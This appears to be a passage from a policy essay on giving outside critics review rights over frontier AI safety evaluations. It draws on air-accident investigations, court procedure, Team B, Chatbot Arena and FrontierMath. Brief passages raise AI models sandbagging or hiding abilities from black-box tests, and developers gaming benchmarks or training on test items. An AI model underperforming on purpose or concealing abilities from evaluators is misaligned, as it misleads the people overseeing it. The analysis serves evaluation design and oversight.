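If a panel has room for only two outsiders, a safety critic and a sceptic of AI risk seem a better choice than two safety critics. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a decision-maker never gains by consulting two fully informed experts who are biased in the same direction. Real critics know different things, so a second safety critic could still add something. Someone other than the developer should pick the outsiders, and injured people, workers and users should be able to propose threats for them to examine.

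### Who takes part in an air-accident investigation?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has let interested companies and unions into its investigations for decades, while keeping out people who may sue those companies or unions. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport. It needs help from people who know the aircraft, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join as "parties". By law, the Federal Aviation Administration is always a party, and the NTSB chooses the others.

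NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative* sets out what the parties agree to. They may not withhold anything relevant. Their engineers work in groups under an NTSB investigator and sign the group's notes, adding any objection they can't resolve. They comment on a draft of the factual report. They can bring outside consultants only in extremely rare cases, and they need permission to tell colleagues elsewhere in their own company what they have learned.

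The parties take no part in the analysis, but they can submit proposed findings, which the NTSB publishes. The agency's five board members then vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). Parties can therefore inspect, comment and have their dissent published, but they can't vote. They don't have standing either, because the agency calls participation a privilege that "confers no rights or benefits" and can remove a party that misbehaves.

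Under the NTSB's rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, the agency may also show one party's confidential information, including trade secrets, to the other parties, while protecting it as far as possible. An aircraft manufacturer that joins an investigation accepts the risk that other parties will see its confidential information.

Claimants, insurers and anyone in a legal position may not represent a party in an NTSB investigation. The NTSB admits only people with technical knowledge it needs, which most victims' families lack. The agency's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) also describes its work as finding facts, without trying to settle anyone's rights or liabilities. A lawyer preparing a lawsuit would have a different purpose, and witnesses might say less in front of one. Families can still sue and obtain evidence through discovery.

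But manufacturers and airlines expect lawsuits too. Their representatives certify that they aren't there to prepare for litigation, but they can't forget what they saw, and their employers may understand the accident long before the families do. According to Salon (1999), lawyers for victims' families complained that the arrangement unfairly excluded their clients, while its defenders said everybody's conflicts of interest balanced out.

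A manufacturer can also mislead investigators. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996, the NTSB relied on Boeing's help. It learned only later that Boeing had not handed over a study of fuel vapour in the centre tanks of military 747s. The balance of interests among the parties failed here because Boeing held all the evidence, and the others could not reveal a study they didn't know existed.

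*Integrity in Government?* (2016), a post on a blog about air-crash litigation, exaggerates when it claims that the NTSB "virtually always" blames the pilot because of manufacturers' influence. The NTSB blamed the loss of Flight 800 on a fuel tank explosion, and pilots' unions, which have a strong reason to resist blaming the crew, are often parties to investigations too. A better criticism is that the balance of interests depends on which parties take part. If the manufacturer, the airline and the union would all prefer to overlook a cause, only the families may want to raise it.

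Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, commissioned RAND to study these problems. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), recommended strengthening the party system rather than abolishing it. RAND judged that the system worked well "under most circumstances", despite conflicts of interest that could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation. It also suggested letting claimants ask the NTSB to reconsider when a lawsuit produces new evidence. The National Academies similarly found that disagreement among the parties can be healthy because it tests opinions, but that some parties try to win over the public before the investigation ends.

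The case for keeping injured people out is weaker for frontier evaluations than for NTSB investigations, because the NTSB is a public agency that doesn't sell aircraft, can demand evidence and can reach its own conclusion. If an AI developer ran the procedure and excluded anyone who might sue, it would be keeping critics out of a process it already controlled. Injured people could reasonably stay out of the technical work if an independent body were in charge and they could still bring it new evidence.

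### Letting an opponent examine secrets

A developer has three things to protect. A thief who stole its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, could run the model. Its trade secrets would help competitors build their own models. Hazardous knowledge, such as the model's correct answers about pathogens, could help someone hurt people. Protective orders deal mainly with trade secrets and are only one way to manage these risks.

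Britain uses special advocates when a court considers intelligence that the government won't show to the person it concerns. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation had not had a proper chance to challenge the case against him. The special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, reads the secret material and argues for the excluded person in a closed hearing. After reading it, the advocate generally needs permission to discuss the case with that person.

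This prevents leaks quite well but makes it hard to mount a defence. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must be told enough of the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. In 2011, most of the UK's special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair.

The ban on talking to the client would do even more damage in AI disputes because the client may be the one who understands the test. Suppose an advocate learns in a closed hearing that the tester stopped each run at 10 million tokens. The client would know whether that was too low, but the advocate couldn't ask. A technical adviser with clearance would help, as would a list of questions the client prepared in advance.

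A critic can read the evidence herself in a secure room, like those that courts use for source code. She can follow up anything odd, and she can't easily copy the files. But she will remember the important parts, so secure rooms suit academics better than a competitor's engineers. She also needs enough time. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that extra information is of little help to evaluators who have no time to use it. They note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

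Some disputes require the model itself, and Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

- With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. This may include the model's written reasoning, or a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It works for finding many dangerous abilities but is unreliable for finding deliberately hidden behaviour.
- With grey-box access, the evaluator can also train the model on new data or see the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts miss. But the probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design.
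- With white-box access, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internal workings. This allows the most accurate assessment and carries the greatest risk of theft.

They suggest that white-box access might suit models whose release depends on the evaluation, which is also when an opponent would most want it. The weights don't have to leave the developer's computers, because an evaluator can work on site or through a restricted interface. Secure enclaves might also help. These are protected computing environments that let someone run an approved analysis without seeing the underlying data, but they need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at this scale.

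*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on 39 experts to examine how access can go wrong. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The paper lists competitors among the likely thieves, along with states, criminals and insiders. Even black-box access is enough to train an imitation of a model. The paper also describes how Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Closing an account doesn't recover weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

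Alternatively, the opponent could write prompts, or code to analyse the developer's records, and a neutral expert could run them and remove anything hazardous from the results. The US Census Bureau has done something similar for economists, who developed their analysis on artificial data before the bureau ran it on confidential records and checked what it could release. To catch dishonest or careless work by the expert, the opponent could slip in some queries it already knew the answers to, about public models. The opponent would take longer to follow up surprising results than it would in a secure room.

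My rough weighing of the risks would be meaningless without assuming competent security, so the table below takes that for granted.

| Method | Weights | Trade secrets | Hazardous knowledge | Main cost to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special advocate | Very low risk | Low, if the advocate has no ties to a rival | Low | Can't discuss the evidence with its own lawyer |
| Secure room | Very low, if the room holds only documents | High for a rival, moderate for others | Moderate, because people remember | Limited time and tools |
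| Black-box access | Low, though a rival could train an imitation | Moderate | High without safeguards on the model | May miss hidden abilities |
| White-box access | High, or moderate on the developer's computers | High | High | Few developers would agree |
| Neutral expert runs the queries | Very low | Low, if the expert limits the number of queries | Low, if the expert screens the answers | Slow to follow up surprises |

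The choice of reviewer and type of access should depend on what the two sides dispute. If they disagree about which runs count as cheating, the opponent needs the transcripts and scoring code, not the model's weights. If the opponent suspects sandbagging, someone may need to train the model further, and a neutral expert could do that. For a test about pathogens, an opponent can often check the method and the number of correct answers without reading the answers. I would let rival developers work only through a neutral expert, and let academics view non-hazardous material in a secure room.

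Any of these arrangements could also restrict what a critic says afterwards. METR, for example, has six levels of confidentiality, uses codenames for unreleased models, and tells staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. That rule is sensible for an evaluator that works with several companies, but a critic who accepted it might have to stay silent about a fault she found. She might also hesitate to repeat criticisms based on public sources, in case the developer accused her of leaking. Some critics would reasonably decline access on these terms.

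### Who pays for the opponent?

A rival developer or a foreign government can pay the costs of a review itself, but most other candidates can't, or would have to neglect other work. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, and a critic who wanted to rerun the tests would also need computing power.

Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, in *Information Gatekeepers*, modelled two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence. They found that when one side's costs rise, it gathers less and the other gathers more. People in their laboratory experiment behaved much as the model predicted. A developer already has the AI model, the logs and the staff, so without funding for critics, most of the evidence will come from the developer. Subsidising critics would make the evidence less one-sided, although the same result implies that the developer may then gather somewhat less.

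Regulators have funded opponents before. In the 1970s, the judge Thomas Berger, who led a Canadian inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, arranged public funding for Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others. Applicants had to show that they represented an interest that deserved a hearing, had an established concern with it, and lacked the money to take part adequately. They also had to account for what they spent. These conditions would fit AI evaluations well, because groups could qualify by representing a missing point of view, whichever side they supported.

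In California, groups that represent customers before the Public Utilities Commission can recover reasonable costs afterwards if they made a "substantial contribution" to its decision, usually by persuading it to adopt some of their arguments. The utility pays and generally recovers the money from its customers. This rewards useful work, much as Tirole's prizes would, but a group without savings may not be able to wait for the money. It also pays nothing for a careful check that finds no fault, though such a check is valuable in a safety evaluation.

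The US Federal Trade Commission began funding participants in its rulemaking in the 1970s. Critics complained that much of the money went to groups that agreed with the commission's staff, and Congress later ended the programme. A fund for AI evaluations would face the same suspicion if the body that ruled on disputes also chose whom to pay.

A levy on frontier developers could pay for the fund, and a separate body could award the grants. Critics would need some money in advance and the rest when they delivered their work, whatever they concluded. Developers could supply computing power directly, as Anthropic supplied METR with tokens, provided they had no say in which tests the critics ran.

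## How could review rights be abused, and what limits the abuse?

Critics with access and money can find more faults in a test, but they can also cause more trouble. A developer can comply with a review on paper while defeating its purpose, and rivals who review each other can agree to go easy on each other. Courts and regulators have faced most of these problems. All of their remedies have drawbacks, and many block some honest objections.

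| Abuse | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objecting in order to cause delay | Deadlines, with work continuing meanwhile | A sound objection may succeed too late | Yes, in US drug regulation |
| Saving an objection until the result is known | No late objections without new evidence | Some real faults go unheard | Yes, in courts |
| Fishing for trade secrets | Penalties for leaks | The secret is still out | Yes, in courts |
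| Leaking test items | Replacement tasks, and a different set for each reviewer | New tasks are expensive | Replacement is common in exams |
| Demanding a test that no model could pass | A trial run on a model that both sides accept as safe | Some real dangers may have no passable test yet | Only a suggestion |
| Manufacturing doubt | Deposits, or costs for groundless challenges | Poorer challengers stay away | Costs in courts; deposits only proposed for AI tests |
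| Choosing a tame opponent | Random choice from a pool | The choice may fall on someone less expert | Yes, with pollution auditors in India |
| Gaming the agreed measure | Separate results for each category | Small categories give noisy results | Mostly proposed |
| Burying reviewers in documents | A limit on irrelevant material | Borderline evidence gets left out | In part, in courts |
| Excessive redaction | A neutral person reads what is hidden | One more person could leak it | Yes, in courts |
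| Publishing only the best of many private tests | A public record of every test | Competitors learn about unreleased models | In medicine; only proposed for AI leaderboards |
| Training on disclosed tests | Held-out tasks | Outsiders can't check the tasks either | Yes, in AI benchmarks |
| Rivals going easy on each other | Outside reviewers, and immunity for whoever confesses first | Companies grow wary of lawful cooperation | Immunity in competition law |

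### Objections that buy time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts petitions from anyone who thinks a medicine is unsafe. Makers of brand-name drugs have used them to argue that cheaper copies need more testing. According to the Federal Trade Commission, ViroPharma, which sold the antibiotic Vancocin, made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three lawsuits against the agency between 2006 and 2012. The FDA rejected the company's arguments in April 2012 and approved competing versions the same day. The commission sued ViroPharma in 2017, but the courts dismissed the case because the alleged conduct had ended years earlier.

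In 2007, Congress barred the FDA from delaying a competing drug because of a petition unless public health requires the delay. The FDA must answer the petition within a fixed period, now 150 days, and the petitioner must certify when it learned the facts it relies on.

An AI developer could likewise keep testing a model while an adjudicator considers an objection. Objections to release are harder to handle because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas the FDA can withdraw a drug. A serious objection should be able to delay the release of such a model for a few days. Rivals will then try to make every objection sound serious, so the adjudicator would need to decide quickly which ones are.

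An opponent could also notice a fault in the protocol, stay silent, and complain only if the model passes. Courts often limit this tactic by treating silence as consent. When a witness is questioned under oath before an American trial, the opposing lawyer must object to the form of a question immediately, while it can still be rephrased, or lose the objection. A review of an AI test could set a similar deadline for objections just before the run. The deadline would need an exception for new evidence, since nobody could have objected to the hidden function in New York's DNA program before reading the code.

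### Secrets and leaked questions

Some challengers care more about getting the evidence than about improving the test. Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022), in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech*, report complaints from defence lawyers that plaintiffs use disputes over search software to run up costs and force companies to reveal confidential information. Those lawyers work for the companies, so they have a reason to complain whether or not the abuse happens, but plaintiffs do have an incentive to use disputes this way.

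Reviewers can also leak secrets by accident. During Apple's patent fight with Samsung, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, received the confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. The firm did not fully black out those terms in an expert's report before making it available to Samsung's staff. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs over the leak, about $2 million. The order gave other firms a reason to be careful, but it could not undo the leak.

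Test items are especially easy to leak because a reader can remember them. In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent employees to sit a new computerised version of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, and they memorised some of the questions. Kaplan gave these questions to the exam's owner to prove that the test was insecure. The owner cut back its testing dates and sued Kaplan. Kaplan had exposed a real weakness but also spoiled some of the questions.

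An opponent could spoil an AI evaluation by publishing its tasks, which could then end up in every developer's training data. Testers could give each reviewer a slightly different set of tasks so that they could trace a leak to its source. They would still have to pay for replacement tasks and, in METR's case, for people to attempt most of them.

### Tests that nothing could pass

In 1958 Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, more food could violate the ban. Regulators tried to allow pesticides in processed food when the risk was trivial, but environmental groups and others sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that the law allowed no exceptions. Four years later Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban. The groups were enforcing the law as written, which shows that a challenger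 can insist on an impossible standard in good faith.

A critic who asks for proof that a model isn't sandbagging may be making a similar demand. The two sides could check by running the proposed test on an older model they both accept as safe. If the older model fails too, the test probably measures something other than the danger in dispute. But this check shouldn't settle the matter alone, because a new ability could create a danger that nobody yet knows how to rule out. The developer might then have to wait until someone finds a way.

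An opponent may not need to run any tests if it can prolong the dispute. In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." The industry only had to show that scientists still disagreed, not that cigarettes were safe. Either side could use the same tactic in a dispute over an AI evaluation. To limit this, an adjudicator can ask each objector to estimate how much the alleged fault would change the result, and can penalize bad objections.

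Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose doing this with deposits. Whoever publishes a result, such as a model's score on a benchmark, puts down a bond B. A challenger who proves the result wrong collects it. If checking costs F and the chance of an error is p, checking pays when

p × B > F, or B > F / p.

With a checking cost of $20,000 and a 10% chance of an error, the bond must exceed $200,000. Shi and Joo also allow for a deposit C, which a challenger loses if the challenge fails. The challenger's expected profit is then

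p × B − F − (1 − p) × C.

Suppose the bond is $300,000 and a result has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Without a deposit, the challenger can expect to make $10,000 by contesting the result. With a deposit of just $20,000, it can expect to lose $8,000, so it doesn't challenge. Shi and Joo suggest subsidising some challengers, which would help. They report no trial of the scheme, and it depends on someone being able to prove the error, so it works better for a miscalculated score than for a dispute over whether a red team should have had four weeks instead of two.

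English courts have long used a related method, making the loser pay much of the winner's legal bill. Because this deters people with little money, the courts normally cap what a claimant can owe in an environmental case at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. Such sums would hardly deter a rival developer, so deposits for AI reviews should rise with the challenger's means.

### Team B reassesses the Soviet threat

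In the mid-1970s, critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet military, and some of its past estimates had been badly wrong. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let 16 outside experts study the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. One panel looked at air defences, another at missile accuracy, and a third at what Soviet leaders wanted. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B.

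In its report, reprinted in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. It argued that the analysts saw nuclear weapons only as a way to deter war and ignored the possibility that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win one.

Team B's challenge was reasonable and partly right. According to the political scientist Richard Betts, hardly anyone disputed that Soviet plans for fighting a war were offensive. But Team B did not clearly separate those plans from the question of whether Soviet leaders wanted a war, and many signs suggested that those leaders were determined to avoid one.

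Team B did worse on weapons. It predicted that the Soviet Union would probably have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It could not get the US Navy's data on Soviet efforts to detect submarines, but still warned that the chance of advanced research was greater than zero, a claim no evidence could have refuted. Raymond Garthoff reviewed the official estimates in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look bigger. Pipes defended the exercise ten years after it took place in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, and in 2003 he still maintained that events had vindicated him on Soviet nuclear strategy, a narrower question on which he has a case.

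Team B was wrong but still influential. Someone leaked its findings to the press soon after the 1976 presidential election, and the official estimate that year moved towards them. The findings later helped justify a large increase in American arms. Bush himself concluded that the method invited manipulation.

Paul Warnke, an arms-control official, blamed the choice of members, all of whom had built their careers on warning about the Soviet Union. That is another reason to pair a safety critic with a sceptic of AI risk. It would also help to ask for predictions as specific as the one about bombers, which could be checked. But that check took eight years, and a developer can't wait that long to release a model.

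### Experts lean towards whoever hires them

A developer can choose a reviewer who is unlikely to cause trouble, even if both are honest. Daniel Murrie and colleagues showed why in a 2013 paper, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for judging whether an offender is dangerous. In return, the experts agreed to score case files for pay. Three weeks later, 108 of them each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored the same offenders, and only four guessed that it was an experiment, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

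Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The two groups' averages differed by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%.

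The gap was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, scored out of 40, than on the other tool, which relies more on fixed facts and less on judgement. Prosecution experts' checklist scores averaged about three points higher than defence experts'. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement should have produced that in under 3%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that some experts showed no bias.

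A short talk with a friendly lawyer shifted the judgments of some trained professionals, though none had a long relationship to protect. An AI evaluator that works with a developer for months and hopes to work with it again probably feels more pressure. Fixed scoring rules should help, which is another reason to decide how to count cheating before the run.

Experts willing to take a case may also have leanings before anyone hires them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and this group was the most opposed to executions. Another 42 would not take these cases for either side. People who agree to review an AI company under its terms may similarly have different leanings from those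 who refuse.

Training reviewers to be careful seems to do little. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and students to judge a child's allegation of abuse for the defence, for lawyers on the child's side, or for the court. The three groups' final ratings did not differ significantly, which is more encouraging than Murrie's result, but the defence group gave more weight to evidence against the child's account. Half the participants used a method designed for intelligence analysts, comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis in a table, but it made no significant difference.

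Taking the choice of auditor away from the company works better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to pick and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some plants got a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing auditors at random.

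Far fewer people are qualified to review frontier AI evaluations than to audit pollution in Gujarat. A random draw might pick someone who has never run a cyber evaluation, or who has just left the developer being evaluated. The pool would have to exclude people with recent ties to the developer, and each side could reject one or two candidates.

### Passing the agreed check

A developer and its critics may agree on a fair-looking measure that the developer knows how to beat. Guha and colleagues give an example from discovery. A company has 800 relevant technical reports and 200 relevant emails. Its software finds 700 of the reports but only 50 of the emails:

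overall recall = (700 + 50) / 1,000 = 75%

recall for reports = 700 / 800 = 87.5%

recall for emails = 50 / 200 = 25%.

The overall figure is within the range that the Broiler Chicken order treated as adequate, but the search missed most of the emails, where people are more likely to admit things.

Epic Games raised this problem in its lawsuit against Apple, saying that 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of one automatically generated email. By Epic's account, Apple could therefore report recall above 75% while finding only 57% of the other relevant documents. The two companies had already agreed on a rule to keep large groups of duplicates out of the calculation, but this did not prevent the dispute.

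Safety tests can hide a weakness in the same way. Suppose a developer tests a safeguard on 1,000 harmful requests, of which 50 concern pathogens. The safeguard blocks 940 of the other 950 and 20 of the 50. It has blocked 96% overall but only 40% of the requests about pathogens. Reporting each category separately would reveal this. However, with only 50 requests the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 7 percentage points,

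so the true rate could easily be 30% or 50%. More requests would narrow that range, at more expense.

Guha and colleagues also point out that a company that is often sued learns from earlier cases where its search software fails, and could choose software whose failures help its case. A developer learns even more about its own models, because it can run a test privately as often as it likes before agreeing to it. A commentator in National Law Review notes suggestions that language models will make elaborate search protocols unnecessary. The models may well search better, but their overall scores can still mislead.

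Other companies hand over too much. In a lawsuit over airline fares, 58% of the documents the search software selected were reported to be relevant. But only 16.7% of the 3.5 million documents the plaintiffs received were relevant, so about 2.9 million weren't. This may have been a mistake. If the families of children killed at Sandy Hook are right, the gun manufacturer Remington is harder to excuse. They complained that it had promised thousands of relevant documents, then sent more than 18,000 random cartoons and 15,000 pictures of people go-karting and socialising.

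A minimum-precision rule would discourage this, but a developer could then leave out anything borderline and say it was following the rule. It might be simpler to start counting the reviewer's time only once the material is in usable order.

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of search software is possible but less of a danger than many fear, partly because judges can punish deliberate tampering. They admit that nobody knows how common such abuse is. A developer that games a voluntary AI review has much less reason to fear punishment from a judge.

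Redaction is harder to police because the opponent can't see what is missing. After an American B-29 bomber crashed in 1948, widows of men on board sued and asked for the accident report. The air force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained no obvious secrets. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court found no fraud, reasoning that even ordinary details about a bomber might have seemed sensitive at the time. Someone neutral could have settled the question in 1953 by reading the report. Anthropic also removed material from METR's assessment, and no neutral person with the authority to judge those redactions has read it yet.

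### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions just before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

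The best of many scores is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error on each score was about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company submitted 27 equally good versions, the best would on average score about two standard errors too high, or 22 points. Real versions also differ in style, so the company can choose the one voters prefer. For example, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

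The paper's simulations are less convincing because the reported gain is about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

Companies with more versions on the site also collected more of its visitors' prompts and could train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

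Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They started investigating because their own model seemed to appear in too few contests. They disclosed this, and their evidence doesn't depend on their motives. Their work is a good example of what an opponent in interest can contribute.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer could submit more versions, and that it wasn't unfair to one company if another chose to run more tests. Its co-founder Ion Stoica said the paper contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently and a limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. LMArena declined to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not test them, but agreed to revise how it selects models for contests. It had already tightened its policy that April, after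 Meta advertised the rank of an experimental Llama 4 model that differed from the one Meta released. In September 2025, LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers, so it now earns money from companies it ranks.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts, so that there is a record of it even if it fails. AI developers could register evaluations with a neutral body that kept the entries sealed until release, which would address much of LMArena's objection.

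### Who had seen the FrontierMath problems?

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024, when leading models could solve fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, critics pointed out that some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions.

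Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, and that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April. This does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and the set of problems had changed. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had not trained on the answers, because its promise was verbal and nobody could check it.

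Epoch has since explained who owns which problems and kept the solutions to 50 of them from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems OpenAI has seen in full, something is wrong. But with only 50 held-out problems, a model that solves about 25% would have to score about 13 percentage points higher on the other 250 before chance became an unlikely explanation. A developer could gain several points from training on the problems without anyone being able to prove it.

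Held-out tasks also require trust in whoever holds them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators hiding part of their process. Outsiders can't look for errors or favouritism in questions they can't read. The tester could let an adverse party inspect a random sample of the tasks, then retire the ones inspected. Epoch has also begun to publish unsolved mathematics problems, which have no answers to leak, but that wouldn't work for most safety tests.

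### Rivals who go easy on each other

BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings about cleaning diesel car exhaust. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had also agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement.

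Frontier developers could reach a similar understanding without meeting. If OpenAI delays Anthropic's release in March by objecting to its test, Anthropic can do the same to OpenAI in June. Both companies would release their models sooner if neither objected. The mutual review that discourages petty objections in MLPerf could therefore discourage sound ones too. Speed tests partly avoid this problem because a company loses sales when a rival exaggerates its own score. A developer may lose little when a rival understates a model's danger, especially if the developer's own model has the same danger.

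Immunity for the first company to confess worked against the carmakers, but it needs an explicit agreement to confess to and an authority that can impose large fines. It could also make developers' lawyers nervous about meetings where their staff share safety research. Giving some of the review rights to people outside the industry would be simpler. A university critic or a campaign group has no model of its own, so a developer can't reward its silence with a lenient review later.

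## Should an opponent be able to veto an evaluation protocol?

A developer may ignore a university critic who can only comment on an evaluation protocol. If she has a veto, the developer can't use the protocol without her consent. But the effect of her refusal depends on what happens to the model if the two sides never agree.

### The default decides whom a veto helps

If a developer cannot release a model until both sides agree on a protocol, an opponent can block the release by refusing to agree. A sincere critic can use this power to get better tests, because a developer that is losing sales every week has a good reason to add the tasks the critic wants. But a rival has no reason to agree to any protocol, and it can reject each draft with a plausible complaint without ever showing that the model is dangerous.

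If the developer may release the model anyway, an opponent who refuses to sign the protocol only prevents the agreed test. A developer that expects a bad result might even offer a protocol that no serious critic would sign, then release the model and blame the critic for the missing test. An opponent who worries about the model would usually prefer a mediocre test to none, so her threat to refuse is weak. In that case, a veto is more useful to a sceptic of AI risk who expects the test to raise a false alarm.

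The company may also already be using the model internally. A rule that blocks only release would let staff keep using it to build its successor. Outsiders would also learn less about it. Months of uneventful public use helped persuade METR to accept Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody could gather such evidence if a veto kept the model inside the company.

A veto could instead stop internal use until the parties agree. The developer would then lose research time as well as sales, which would give the critic much more power and make a mistaken refusal more harmful. The rule would also need an exception for testing, because the parties couldn't settle their dispute without running the model.

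A better default would be one that neither side likes much. For example, the last protocol they agreed on could apply until they replace it, and the developer couldn't give the model new permissions until it passed that protocol's tests. The critic then couldn't stop the model just by refusing to agree, and the developer would still have to test it. But old tests go out of date. A model may score so high on an old test of dangerous abilities that the result can't rule out danger, which helps the critic. An old test of safeguards may leave out the newest attacks, which helps the developer. And there may be no earlier protocol for a new kind of danger.

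### The arithmetic of unanimity

Each additional party with a veto makes deadlock more likely. Suppose four parties must approve a protocol that is in fact fair, and each accepts it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Then

P(all four accept) = 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

P(at least three accept) = 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 ≈ 82%.

Even four fairly reasonable opponents, who each reject only one fair protocol in five, will fail to agree more often than not. For all four to accept a fair protocol nine times out of ten, each would have to accept about 97% of the time.

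Real parties would not decide independently, and the result depends heavily on how their decisions are related. In the first three rows below, each party still accepts 80% of fair protocols.

| How the parties behave | All four accept | At least three accept |
|---|---|---|
| They decide independently | 41% | 82% |
| They always make the same decision | 80% | 80% |
| No two of them ever reject the same protocol | 20% | 100% |
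| One always refuses, and the others decide independently | 0% | 51% |

Four safety researchers who have read the same papers might resemble the second row. A panel that includes a safety critic and a sceptic of AI risk is more like the third, since the two would tend to dislike different protocols. Its members are less likely to share a blind spot, but they will also find it harder to agree unanimously. The last row describes a panel that includes a rival who gains from delay.

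The figure of 0.8 can also change. Negotiation should raise it, but a party that knows its consent is essential may reject a fair protocol to get something more. It has less reason to try this if the others can outvote it.

Requiring all four parties to approve a protocol is better at stopping unfair ones than requiring only three. If each party independently accepts an unfair protocol with probability 0.3, all four accept it less than 1% of the time, while at least three accept it about 8% of the time.

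### German works councils

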